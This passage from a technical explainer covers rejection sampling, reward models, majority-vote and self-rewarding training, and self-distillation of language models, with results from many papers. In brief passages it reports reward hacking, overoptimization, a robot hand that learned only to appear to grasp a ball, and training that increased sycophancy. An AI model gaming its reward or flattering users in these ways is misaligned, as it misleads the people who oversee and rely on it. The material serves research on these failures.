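STaR makes this worse by giving the model the right answer as a hint after a failed attempt. The model can then end with that answer however poor its argument, which pushes $g$ towards 1. In the 10 percent case, up to 90 percent of the accepted samples would then be unsound, unless the hint also improved the reasoning. Singh and colleagues tried these hints in preliminary experiments and saw a substantial increase in solutions with a correct answer but incorrect reasoning. They left the hints out of ReST-EM, but did not publish a false positive rate with or without them.

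Meta filtered Llama 3's step-by-step math solutions first by their final answers and then by their reasoning. It trained one reward model to judge outcomes and another to judge individual steps, and discarded solutions with faulty intermediate steps. Meta also used Llama 3 to check whether solutions were valid, and ran the code in solutions that mixed prose with Python, which exposed some of the broken arguments. These filters can catch the lucky division, but they replace part of a reliable check with a learned one that makes its own mistakes.

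### Human judges and reward models

People can judge qualities that no test measures, but they can prefer an answer that only looks right. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, cite a robotic hand that was trained with human feedback and learned only to appear to grasp a ball. People are also slow and expensive, so large pipelines use a reward model for most of the selecting.

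A reward model agrees with human choices more often when one answer is clearly better than the other. Meta trained two reward models for the chat version of Llama 2, one for helpfulness and one for safety, because the two goals can conflict. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that the helpfulness model agreed with annotators on 80.7 percent of pairs where they rated one answer significantly better. On pairs they rated as nearly equal, agreement was 54.7 percent, slightly above the 50 percent expected by chance. The model's average agreement was 63.2 percent, compared with 58.6 percent for GPT-4.

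Meta argues that a reward model's accuracy matters most when answers are clearly different, and choosing the worse of two nearly equal answers does lower quality only slightly. But the best few of many samples from one model are often close in quality, so a slight bias toward length or flattery in the reward model can determine which sample is selected across thousands of prompts.

Llama 2 went through five versions. Up to the fourth, Meta used only rejection-sampling fine-tuning, with samples from the 70-billion-parameter model and the best reward model then available. Meta trained the smaller models on the large model's highest-scoring samples, a form of distillation. Later, it added PPO after the rejection-sampling step. The *Llama 2* paper plots rewards for up to 100 samples per prompt but does not give the number used in training. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*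 (2025) notes that such details are often poorly documented, including how developers choose prompts and reward models and order the stages.

In the same plots, the highest reward rises with the number of samples while the median stays the same. Meta treats the gap between them as the potential gain from selection, though it measures that gain with the selector's own scores. The best sampling temperature also shifted during training, so Meta had to readjust it. For the model after RLHF, it was between 1.2 and 1.3 when drawing 10 to 100 samples.

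The third version of Llama 2 was trained only on the best samples from the second. It improved overall but lost some abilities. For example, it was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming lines. Meta then added the top samples from all earlier versions to the training data. *Llama 2* reports that this fixed the problem and considerably improved performance, but gives no figures. Meta discovered the loss by reading the model's poems, so similar losses elsewhere could easily have gone unnoticed.

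For Llama 3, Meta typically drew between 10 and 30 samples per prompt, usually from the best model of the previous round, and kept the one with the highest reward. It ran six rounds, each with new human preferences and with SFT followed by DPO. Among other checks besides the reward model, answers to non-English prompts first had to match the prompt's language and script. Meta skipped rejection sampling for tool use, where it brought no gains. Annotators instead compared two candidate messages at each step and edited one if both had major problems.

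A strict filter can also do harm by removing too many difficult prompts. Many of Llama 3's programming answers couldn't be run because they mixed code with explanation or contained only fragments. Meta therefore used earlier versions of Llama 3 to score them, with one point for correctness and one for style, and kept only the answers that earned both. Benchmark results fell because the filter had removed a disproportionate number of answers to difficult prompts. Meta then revised the answers to the hardest prompts until they passed, which brought difficult prompts back into the data. Raising any quality threshold can cause the same problem if nobody tracks which prompts survive.

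### Pipelines since 2024

Many later pipelines combine selection with reinforcement learning. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, first trained a model called R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, rewarding it for correct answers and for putting its reasoning between the right tags. Its score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). But its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, and a reward for correct answers does not penalise either fault.

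For R1 itself, DeepSeek started with a few thousand conversational examples, ran reinforcement learning, and then used rejection sampling to build a new SFT set of about 600,000 reasoning examples and another 200,000 on subjects such as writing. After training on this set, it ran a second stage of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek used no learned reward model for reasoning tasks, because it had seen such models lead to reward hacking in large-scale training. It had no alternative for general requests, but it used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the second stage's 1,700 steps. To reduce bias in its helpfulness reward model, DeepSeek had DeepSeek-V3 compare each training pair four times with the answers in random order, and kept the preferred and rejected answers similar in length overall.

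According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek trained expert models for areas such as programming and mathematics, then filtered their answers to make SFT data for the final model. The aim was to keep R1's accuracy without its wordiness. For creative writing, role-play and simple questions, an earlier DeepSeek model wrote the answers and human annotators verified them.

*Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) follows DeepSeek's example with a model for agents that act in the physical world. After a first stage of reinforcement learning, the model wrote four chains of reasoning for each query, and three filters reduced these to about a million examples. The developers then went back to the pretrained checkpoint, trained it on those examples, and gave it a second stage of reinforcement learning. As with ReST-EM's restarts, the new model learns from the selected outputs without inheriting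 the earlier model's parameter changes.

One of the three filters guards against lucky guesses by favouring queries on which the retained samples agree about the answer. If an unsound sample picks the right one of five options by chance, three more independent guesses will all match it less than 1 percent of the time. The filter fails when the samples are not independent, because a misconception shared by all of them also makes them agree.

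### Filtering against a written safety policy

Safety training needs a different kind of check, because whether an answer is acceptable often depends on rules that a company has written. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) introduces a method for teaching models these rules directly, which OpenAI used on its o-series reasoning models. Given a user's request, the model reasons about which parts of the policy apply and then drafts an answer. According to *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026), a reward model filters the combinations of prompt, reasoning and answer, and those that pass become the training set. Reinforcement learning often follows. BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, says that at this stage a model scores answers against the written specification, in place of human labellers.

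A written policy has some advantages over a reward model trained on preferences. Developers can read the standard, argue about it and change a rule without collecting thousands of new comparisons. The judge can fail an answer that reveals how to make a weapon, however helpful the answer sounds. But the judge still has to interpret the rules, and it has no guidance in cases they don't cover. It can also check only whether the written reasoning cites the right rule, not whether the model would follow that rule elsewhere.

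The quality of the samples before filtering matters as well as the filter. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* studied the version in which a stronger model supplies the reasoning for a weaker one, and counted how often the stronger models gave harmful responses to the training prompts. Larger models did so less often, which leaves the filter fewer harmful answers to catch. The paper attributes the unsafe behaviour that remains after training to the base model, so training on harmless samples does not guarantee that this behaviour will disappear.

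### More samples, more of the reward model's mistakes

Suppose one answer in a thousand is bad but gets a higher score from the reward model than any good answer. Best-of-N picks such an answer whenever one is among the samples, which happens 0.4 percent of the time with four samples per prompt, 3 percent with 30, and 63 percent with 1,000. The reward model is equally accurate in each case, but drawing more samples makes it more likely that at least one is a bad answer it scores too highly.

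Gao and colleagues measured the effect, which they call overoptimization. Human judgements would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters played the part of the human. They trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its choices, used those to select outputs, and had the large "gold" model score the winners. The selecting model's score kept rising with $N$, while the gold score rose and then fell. For best-of-N, the gold score fitted

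$$R = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$$

where $R$ is the gain over the starting model and KL is the divergence from that model, calculated with the usual best-of-N formula. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from data up to $N = 1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

The curve is a parabola in $d$ that peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. The gain returns to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. Because the divergence grows only with the logarithm of $N$, the gain declines slowly past the peak. If the peak is at $N = 100$, the formula gives 86 percent of the peak gain at $N = 10$ and 92 percent at $N = 1{,}000$, and the gain reaches zero at about $N = 5$ million. On these assumptions, Llama 3's 10 to 30 samples would capture most of the benefit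 at little risk. With a weaker reward model, the gain would peak at a smaller $N$.

Ordinary random error does not explain the decline. If quality and error are independent and both normally distributed, a higher score always indicates higher quality on average. With equal variances, half of each increase in score is real and half is error, so quality improves by less than the score does, but it doesn't fall. Gao and colleagues conclude that other kinds of error must be involved, and mainly blame outputs unfamiliar to the reward model. For example, a reward model may learn from its training data that longer answers are better, and keep rewarding length well after it stops helping.

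Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, show that the outcome depends on the top of the ranking. If $Q(u)$ is the average true quality of answers whose score beats a fraction $u$ of the model's samples, the expected quality of the winner is

$$V(N) = \int_0^1 Q(u)\,N u^{N-1}\,du$$

Best-of-N multiplies an answer's probability by $N u^{N-1}$. At $N = 64$, about half of the winners come from the top 1 percent of scores, so a reward model that does well on average can still select badly. Quality can fall as $N$ grows only if $Q$ decreases somewhere. If very large errors are common enough, an extreme score eventually carries no information about quality, and the winners are no better than average. If bad answers also have the most erratic scores, the winners can be worse than a random choice.

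To find out how often this happens, Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five kinds of task with checkable answers, with 32 responses per prompt. In 6 of the 65 combinations, the top eighth of the ranking was less accurate than the model's average answer. All six involved Python programming, so nearly half of the reward models failed in this way on that task. Accuracy with Eurus-RM-7B peaked at $N = 2$ and had fallen by 5.9 percentage points at $N = 32$. With Starling-7B and InternLM2-7B, selection lowered accuracy from the start, and the loss reached about 17 points. Even a reward model with 340 billion parameters lost 7.6 points. In programming, however, unit tests can often replace the reward model.

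In a separate mathematics experiment with up to 256 answers per problem, no reward model given both the question and the answer showed a statistically clear decline in accuracy. One did when given only the answer, with accuracy peaking at $N = 4$ and ending 6.0 points lower at $N = 256$. The missing question may not have caused the decline, because the input format had also changed, and the decline did not recur when the researchers hid the question but left the format unchanged.

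More preference data raises the peak gain, but slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, again using a larger reward model in place of human judges. The best gain at any $N$ grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so squaring that number would raise the gain by about 40 percent. Under their theory, the KL divergence should also grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, which for best-of-N means increasing $N$ roughly in proportion to the data. Neither this study nor the one by Gao and colleagues captures the errors that human judges make.

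A second quality check can help if its mistakes differ from the reward model's. Meta found that Llama 3's quality ratings often disagreed with the reward model's scores, and that accepting examples rated highly by either one identified the most good examples. This rule recovers good answers that one of them underrates, but it also accepts bad answers that either one overrates. Requiring high ratings from both would accept fewer bad answers but reject more good ones. Combining several reward models is another option, but *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) says that organisations typically train only one per domain because of the cost.

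Fine-tuning on the winners can further amplify the reward model's mistakes, because the next round starts from a model that already favours high scores. If a fraction $F$ of the original model's outputs score below some level, a fraction $F^N$ do so after one ideal round of best-of-N, and $F^{N^2}$ after two. Two rounds of best-of-30 with the same reward model therefore amount to best-of-900, and four rounds of best-of-10 to best-of-10,000. Meta collected new preferences from the latest Llama 2 models to keep its reward model accurate on their outputs. New preferences can correct the mistakes that earlier rounds amplified, if the annotators notice them.

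## Letting the model judge its own samples

An answer key, a unit test or a human judge can correct a model's errors. When a model scores its own samples, it gets no outside information, so it is not obvious how training on the highest-scoring samples could improve it. The data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, seems to rule out such improvement because it implies that self-training cannot create information the model lacks.

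However, a model can contain knowledge that ordinary sampling rarely brings out, as Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) argue in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*. Checking that 83 times 97 is 8,051 is much faster than finding the factors of 8,051. Language models, too, are often better at checking an answer than at producing one, a difference researchers call the generation-verification gap. A developer can exploit this gap by sampling many answers, having the model pick the best, and training on those. Training stores the result of this compute-heavy search in the model's parameters, so a single sample can later be as good as the best of fifty.

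The gap is not equally wide everywhere. A model that does not know the year of a treaty can't check the year either.

### Sharpening

A self-reward is a quality score that a model computes for its own output, and sharpening means moving the model's probability onto outputs with a high self-reward. Huang and colleagues build their theory on the simplest self-reward, the log-probability of the whole answer under the starting model $p$:

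$$r_{\text{self}}(y \mid x) = \log p(y \mid x)$$

Computing this score for a given answer is easy, but finding the answer with the highest score is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently for every model. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token, can miss the highest-scoring answer. For example, a model might start its answer with token A 60 percent of the time and token B 40 percent of the time. After A, it splits evenly between two continuations, so each of those answers has a probability of 30 percent. After B, it has only one continuation, so that answer has a probability of 40 percent. Greedy decoding starts with A and therefore misses the most likely answer.

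Let $y^*(x)$ be the highest-scoring answer to prompt $x$. A new model $\hat p$ is $(\epsilon, \delta)$-sharpened if

$$P_x\big[\hat p(y^*(x) \mid x) \ge 1-\delta\big] \ge 1-\epsilon$$

With $\epsilon = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the model must give the highest-scoring answer at least 90 percent of the time on at least 95 percent of prompts. Getting $\delta$ below one half is already useful, because if an answer has more than half the total probability, each of its tokens is the most likely one at that step, and greedy decoding will find it.

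SFT-Sharpening is rejection-sampling fine-tuning on best-of-$N$ samples, with a self-reward as the selector. It can only work if $y^*$ turns up among the samples. Huang and colleagues measure this with the coverage coefficient,

$$C = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{p(y^*(x) \mid x)}\right]$$

which is the average number of samples needed to see the best answer once. A few hard prompts can dominate the average. If nine prompts give their best answer half the time and a tenth gives it once in a thousand samples, $C$ is about 102.

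Huang and colleagues proved that any method that only samples from the starting model and scores the samples needs, in the worst case, a total number of samples at least proportional to $C$. SFT-Sharpening comes close to that minimum. Drawing more samples for harder prompts reduces the total. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unlikely answers can avoid the dependence on $C$, but only under further assumptions about the model.

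### Log-probability as the selector

The theory shows how to reach the highest-scoring answer, but not whether that answer is correct. Huang and colleagues tested this with seven models, including GPT-3.5, Mistral-7B and several small models from Microsoft's Phi family, on six tasks in mathematics, logic and college science. They drew 50 samples per question, kept the one with the highest log-probability, and compared its accuracy with that of greedy decoding. Selection was always more accurate than a single random sample, but it was less accurate than greedy decoding in 18 of the 42 combinations of model and task.

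Some of these losses were only a percent or two and may be noise. Huang and colleagues give two reasons for the larger ones. A weak model's probabilities don't reliably indicate correctness, and log-probability tends to be higher for short answers, because every additional token multiplies the probability by a number below one. Short answers to grade-school mathematics problems leave out the reasoning, and GPT-3.5 lost 11.8 percent of its accuracy on these problems. Dividing the log-probability by the number of tokens removed that loss, and taking a majority vote among the 50 samples gave even higher accuracy.

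| Self-reward | Combinations below greedy decoding (of 42) | Mistral-7B, competition mathematics | GPT-3.5, grade-school mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | 18 | +26.1% | −11.8% |
| Log-probability per token | 10 | +28.6% | +1.2% |
| Majority vote | 2 | +72.2% | +18.2% |

The percentages are changes relative to greedy accuracy, so small gains can look large. Log-probability raised the accuracy of Llama 3.2 3B on college physics by 127 percent, but from 14.7 percent, worse than guessing among four options.

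A better selector could have improved accuracy much further. Mistral-7B solved 23.0 percent of the competition problems with greedy decoding, but at least one of its 50 samples was correct for 81.9 percent of them.

Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned on the samples with the highest log-probability. Phi-3.5-Mini's accuracy rose by 19 percent on competition mathematics, 12 percent on logic puzzles and 2 percent on grade-school mathematics. Mistral-7B's accuracy rose by 9 percent on competition mathematics. These figures are probably at the high end, because they picked combinations of model and task where selection had already looked promising and reported the best model from each training run. Mistral-7B spent about 90 percent of its training steps recovering from an initial drop, which they suspect came from poorly tuned settings.

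### Majority vote

A majority-vote selector treats the most common final answer as correct and keeps the samples that reach it. In effect, the self-reward for an answer is its total probability across all the reasoning paths that lead to it, so the method doesn't penalize long reasoning. It needs answers that a program can compare, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters.

Training a model on its majority-vote answers makes its most common answer to each question more common. Accuracy therefore moves towards the share of questions on which the most common answer is right. Suppose there are ten questions with two possible answers each, and the model is right 60 percent of the time on seven of them and 40 percent of the time on the other three. Its average accuracy is 54 percent. If training makes the model always give its most common answer, its accuracy rises to 70 percent. But it is then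 never right on the other three questions, so drawing more samples no longer helps with them.

Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) applies this idea to the questions the model will be tested on, without access to the correct answers. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested TTRL with five small models on six benchmarks. Accuracy rose in 23 of the 30 combinations and fell in four, and training collapsed in the other three. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct improved from 43.1 to 52.7 percent on problems from the AMC, an American school competition. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct fell from 39.5 to 10.9 percent on the mathematics questions of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test.

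In the same experiments, a method called RENT, which rewards the model for confident predictions without taking a vote, collapsed in 11 of the 30 combinations. Wang and colleagues reported the last model from each run instead of the best one. This is the fairer test because a developer without an answer key would not know when accuracy had started to fall.

### The model as its own judge

Some requests, such as one to write a letter of condolence, have no final answer to count. For these, *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) had Llama 2 70B grade its own responses in writing.

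Yuan and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on 3,200 human-written responses and 1,630 examples of grading. To make the grading examples, they had an earlier fine-tuned version of the model write justifications and scores for human responses, then kept those whose ranking agreed with human rankings. The model then wrote four responses to each new prompt and graded each one three times on a five-point scale, with points for qualities such as relevance and usefulness. The responses with the highest and lowest average grades formed a pair for DPO. Yuan and colleagues did this twice, with 3,964 pairs and then 6,942.

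When GPT-4 compared responses, the model after one round of self-rewarding beat its predecessor on 55.5 percent of test prompts and lost on 11.7 percent. The second-round model beat the first-round model on 47.7 percent and lost on 12.5 percent. Across the three models, the win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general helpfulness, rose from 9.9 to 15.4 to 20.4 percent. The model's grades also agreed better with human rankings, but the model did not improve at mathematics or logical reasoning. Yuan and colleagues infer that the training mainly helps a model use what it already knows, as we would expect from sharpening.

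The experiment used more outside information than its name suggests. Human rankings shaped the grading examples, a separate model wrote the new prompts, and Claude 2 compared successive versions to determine when to stop training. The grading prompt gives a point for responses written from "an AI Assistant's perspective", so it rewards style as well as quality.

Later versions are designed to improve the model's judging. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) has the model judge individual reasoning steps, because earlier self-rewarding methods do poorly on mathematics. Meta-Rewarding has the model compare its own judgments and trains it on the better ones. According to the survey *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026), Meta-Rewarding clearly outperformed the original method, though the gains shrank in later rounds.

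### Several checks in a row

Stricter checking can make self-judging work on mathematics too. In *Self-Verified Distillation*, Lee and Liang (2026) started with Qwen3 models that already had extensive training in reasoning and gave them about 53,000 mathematics, 26,000 science and 9,000 programming questions without answers. Each model wrote eight solutions to each question and checked each one in three ways. It first tested cycle consistency by reconstructing the question from the solution and comparing it with the original. It then checked the solution for errors of fact and logic, and finally for correctness. It ran each check five times, and a solution entered the training set only if it passed all 15.

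Qwen3-4B, the middle of three sizes, improved the most. Its average score over ten runs of AIME 2026 rose from 59.3 to 69.3 percent, or three more problems out of 30. On GPQA Diamond it rose from 50.8 to 60.4 percent, and on a recent set of programming problems from 37.5 to 41.9. The 8-billion-parameter model gained only 2.7 points on AIME. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, went from 16.7 to 26.4 percent on GPQA Diamond, but guessing among the four answer choices would score 25. Its score fell slightly on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions.

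The results depended on the filter. In programming, training on unfiltered solutions made Qwen3-4B worse, although other researchers have improved code generation without a filter. Too strict a filter could also hurt results when the model wrote few solutions per question, because too little data remained.

Lee and Liang also replaced the three checks with one prompt, again repeated five times, in which they asked the model whether the solution was correct. The average gain on two mathematics tests fell from 8.4 points to 4.9. They attribute the difference to the variety of the checks, but the full procedure also called the model 20 times per solution, compared with five for the single prompt, so part of the benefit may come from the additional calls.

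The final comparison used the original models without training and ran the same checks on each test problem, which took up to 168 calls. The trained models, answering once, scored higher in five of six comparisons. This supports the idea that training can store the result of a search.

### Alignment on fully self-made data

In *Aligning Large Language Models via Fully Self-Synthetic Data*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) have the model write the prompts as well. Their method, Self-Alignment Optimization (SAO), gives the model a persona from a public collection and asks for a question that such a person might pose. The model writes two responses, picks the one it judges better, and is then trained on the pairs with SimPO, a variant of DPO. Using personas reduced the share of repeated prompts from 45.7 percent to 0.7 percent.

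Training on 60,000 such examples raised the win rate of Google's Gemma-2-9B-it on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 38.1 to 66.0 percent. The length-controlled win rate, which corrects for the grader's preference for long answers, rose from 51.1 to 69.2 percent. The average over six standard tests of knowledge and reasoning stayed at about 74 percent, although the score on grade-school mathematics fell by two points. SimPO training on UltraFeedback, a dataset with outside preference labels, lowered the average to 70 percent.

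Yin and colleagues then compared judges on a smaller set of 10,000 examples. Training on Gemma's own judgments gave a win rate of 74.0 percent, compared with 68.5 for GPT-4o-mini's, 52.8 for GPT-4o's and 41.4 for a separate reward model's. Random choices gave only 8.8 percent, so the improvement did not come from the training procedure alone. After correction for length, however, GPT-4o-mini's judgments did slightly better than Gemma's, at 71.5 percent against 70.3. Oddly, GPT-4o was a worse judge than the smaller GPT-4o-mini. The ranking may reflect how closely each judge's preferences matched the benchmark's.

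A second round raised the win rate from 74.1 to 86.5 percent but the length-controlled rate only from 70.3 to 74.1 percent, so much of the gain probably came from longer answers. The method also needs a model that is already a competent judge. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct got worse after training on its own preferences, though the smaller Gemma-2-2B-it improved.

### When the judge shares the mistake

Self-judging works badly when the model makes an error and fails to notice it. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model gives the wrong one 60 percent of the time. A majority vote picks the wrong answer 68 percent of the time with five samples, 93 percent with 51, and 98 percent with 101. If the vote picks the wrong answer and training fits the accepted samples perfectly, the model will then give that answer every time.

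Smaller training steps lead to the same result. If each round moves the model halfway towards the accepted samples, one wrong vote raises the share of wrong answers from 60 to 80 percent. The next vote among five samples then has a 94 percent chance of being wrong. If it is wrong, the share rises to 90 percent, and the chance of another wrong vote rises to 99 percent.

Wang and colleagues separate this problem from bad luck in sampling. With two possible answers, the probability that the vote is wrong is

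$$U = B + (1-2B)V$$

Here $B$ is 1 if the model's most common answer is wrong and 0 if it is right, and $V$ is the chance that the sampled majority differs from the most common answer. Drawing more samples shrinks $V$ exponentially, so $U$ approaches $B$. More votes therefore make the label more stable but do not correct it when the model's most common answer is wrong. The developer cannot tell which questions have this problem, because the model can give the same wrong answer in every sample.

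Wrong majorities are much more common on harder questions, according to *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), and a model has the most to learn from these questions. Training with GRPO adds another problem because it gives accepted samples more weight when they are rarer. A sample from a 20 percent plurality gets four times the weight of one from an 80 percent majority. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) therefore proposes rewarding an answer only when it has strong support and a clear lead over the runner-up. This excludes weak majorities but still rewards strong majorities that are wrong.

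A judge that gives written verdicts has the same weakness. Suppose that of 100 solutions, 50 are correct, 40 contain careless slips and 10 rest on a misconception that the judge shares. The judge accepts solutions with slips half the time and the others 95 percent of the time. If five independent verdicts must all accept a solution, about 39 correct solutions remain, along with one that contains a slip and eight that rest on the misconception. The share of correct solutions has risen from 50 to 81 percent, but the share with the misconception has also risen, from 10 to 16 percent. Requiring ten more verdicts would remove nearly all the remaining slips, but solutions with the misconception would still make up a sixth of the data.

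Training on such data can therefore raise average accuracy while entrenching the misconceptions. Something similar may explain why Africa and Mani found that self-agreement training generally reduced reward hacking but increased sycophancy. Lee and Liang warn that their method can reinforce systematic mistakes and make a model more confident in flawed reasoning. Training a separate verifier does not help if its examples come from the model's own majority votes. *TRUER* (2026) points out that the verifier can then learn the majority's wrong answers.

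Judges can also be biased towards their own text. The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) cites three studies from 2024 that found this self-preference in language models. One of them, by Xu and colleagues, also found that the bias grows during self-rewarding training. The survey also describes judges that contradict themselves, for example by preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, or by grading the same answer differently on different attempts. Averaging several grades, as Yuan and colleagues did, reduces the random part of this inconsistency but does not remove any constant preference.

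Self-preference does less harm in selection than one might expect, because the candidates usually all come from the same model. If the judge adds one point to everything the model writes, the ranking does not change. With a fixed pass mark, however, a response that deserves three points gets four and may pass. The bonus also matters if it is larger for some samples, such as those in the model's most typical phrasing. Selection would then make that phrasing more common, and the next round's judge might favour it even more. Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *Self-Generative Adversarial Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models*, warn of this kind of drift in self-rewarding models and propose continually training the judge on real examples.

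Yin and colleagues' experiments suggest that self-preference did not drive their results, because the quality of the judge mattered more than whose responses it judged. Before training, Gemma's length-controlled win rate was 56.5 percent. It rose to 70.3 percent when Gemma was trained on its own responses and judgments, and to 67.3 percent when Llama-3-8B wrote the responses and Gemma judged them. When Gemma wrote the responses and Llama judged them, the rate rose to only 58.4 percent.

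Three other large models, used as graders, also scored the Gemma trained on its own judgments higher than the original. With Llama-3.3-70B as grader, the trained model's win rate rose from 45.2 to 73.1 percent, but its length-controlled win rate rose only from 64.2 to 68.3 percent. The graders may therefore share Gemma's bias toward long answers.

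## Training on the model's own samples with little or no selection

If a developer drops the judge and fine-tunes a model on everything it writes, the average first update is zero. With no selection, $a(x,y)$ is 1 for every answer, so the target distribution $q$ is the model itself. The expected gradient at the start is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\big[\nabla \log p(y \mid x)\big] = \sum_y p(y \mid x)\,\frac{\nabla p(y \mid x)}{p(y \mid x)} = \nabla \sum_y p(y \mid x) = \nabla 1 = 0$$

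Suppose a toy model gives answer A 75 percent of the time and B 25 percent. Training on a sample of A raises A's score by 0.25 units, while training on a sample of B lowers it by 0.75. A comes up three times as often, so the two effects cancel on average.

The gradients from the model's own samples cancel only on average. Any particular batch contains slightly too many of some answers, so the model drifts at random. A systematic effect requires a change to the target, such as different sampling settings or extra context. The choice of prompts alone cannot create a systematic effect, because the expected gradient is zero for every prompt, but it determines where the other changes apply.

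### Simple self-distillation

Changing the sampling settings can have a large effect. In *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues at Apple (2026) fine-tuned six models, each on its own solutions to about 10,000 competitive programming problems, with one solution per problem. They removed only empty answers and single-line stubs and never ran the code.

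However, they changed the model's token probabilities before sampling. For Qwen3-30B-Instruct, they set the temperature to 1.6 and then truncated the distribution to remove unlikely tokens. Top-k truncation keeps the $k$ most likely tokens, here 20. Top-p truncation keeps the smallest group of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$, here 0.8. The program then rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to one.

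All six models improved on LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 131 recent programming problems. "Thinking" models write out long reasoning before they answer.

| Model | Pass@1 before | Pass@1 after | Pass@5 before | Pass@5 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 12.7 | 16.2 | 23.0 | 24.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 34.0 | 41.5 | 41.0 | 56.8 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 54.5 | 57.8 | 67.5 | 71.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 42.4 | 55.3 | 53.5 | 71.6 |
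| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 66.1 | 68.2 | 76.7 | 80.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 69.1 | 74.4 | 86.1 | 88.0 |

In the four Qwen models, pass@5 rose more than pass@1, so the training did not simply make them repeat one solution. Zhang and colleagues tuned the temperatures on this benchmark, which may have inflated the results. On an older set of 374 problems, Qwen3-30B-Instruct still rose from 45.8 to 54.3 percent, but Llama and Qwen3-30B-Thinking gained only 0.8 points each.

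Tuning the sampling temperature helped the original Qwen3-30B-Instruct less than training did. When Zhang and colleagues varied the temperature, the original model scored between 41.3 and 43.5 percent, at best 11.8 points below the trained model. For Qwen3-30B-Thinking, training's remaining advantage over temperature tuning was 1.1 points.

They also trained Qwen3-30B-Instruct on deliberately bad data, sampled at a temperature of 2 without truncation. About 62 percent of the outputs contained no usable code, and many turned into multilingual gibberish partway through. The model still improved from 42.4 to 48.1 percent at the best combination of checkpoint and test temperature, so learning from correct programs cannot be the main reason for the gain.

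### How truncation reshapes the model

Zhang and colleagues explain the gains by distinguishing two kinds of position in a program. At a "lock", only one token is right, such as the name of a variable defined earlier, but many wrong tokens share some leftover probability. At a "fork", several tokens could begin a good solution, such as a loop or a recursive call. A low temperature makes errors at locks less likely but makes the model take the same branch at most forks, and a high temperature does the opposite.

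The toy model has 16 tokens. At each lock, the correct token has a probability of 75 percent and the other 15 share the rest. Sampling at a temperature of 0.9 with a top-p of 0.85 leaves only two tokens, and a model that fits those samples perfectly gives the correct one a probability of 94.8 percent. When sampled directly, this model gets through three locks in a row 85 percent of the time, up from 42 percent before training. At a fork, the same settings keep five tokens, and the correct one's probability rises only from 14.8 to 16.9 percent. Because the trained model is more reliable at locks, a higher temperature at test time does less harm. The toy model's best success rate rises from 8.3 percent, at a temperature of 0.64, to 13.8 percent, at 2.09.

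In general, if $S$ is the set of tokens that survive truncation after the text $s$, the target is

$$q(v \mid s) = \frac{p(v \mid s)^{1/T}}{\sum_{u \in S} p(u \mid s)^{1/T}} \quad \text{for } v \in S$$

and zero for every other token. At $T = 1$, this is the filtered distribution for a yes/no selector, with single tokens in place of whole answers. So the method does select, using the model's own probabilities, and truncation amounts to sharpening one token at a time. A temperature above 1 partly offsets this by evening out the tokens that remain.

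The explanation also has a gap. Under the formula, a perfectly fitted model is just the original with different sampling rules, so applying the training settings and then the test settings to the original would match it without any training. Zhang and colleagues tested the original only with the standard single pass of temperature followed by truncation. In the gibberish experiment, a perfect fit to untruncated samples at a temperature of 2 would give the original model at twice the temperature, yet changing the original's temperature had little effect in the range they tried. How the network generalises from an imperfect fit probably matters too.

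The training prompts were all programming problems, which affected how some of the models did on other tasks. Llama often answered mathematics questions with a block of code and no final number after training, and its score on AIME 2024 fell from 4.7 to 0.3 percent. Qwen3-4B-Instruct's score fell from 61.3 to 55.0 percent on the same test, and from 47.5 to 31.7 on writing shell commands. The two 30-billion-parameter models stayed within about two points of their original scores on most tests outside competitive programming.

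Other researchers have had less success without a filter. In *UniSD*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that simple self-distillation lowered Qwen2.5-7B's average over six benchmarks by 0.6 points. But they tested with greedy decoding, which would not show most of the benefit that Zhang and colleagues describe, because neither truncation nor temperature changes which token is most likely. In *The Verifier is the Curriculum* (2026), a study of code generation, only self-distillation with the strictest filter beat the control, in line with Lee and Liang's result for unfiltered programs.

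### Teaching the model with the answer in view

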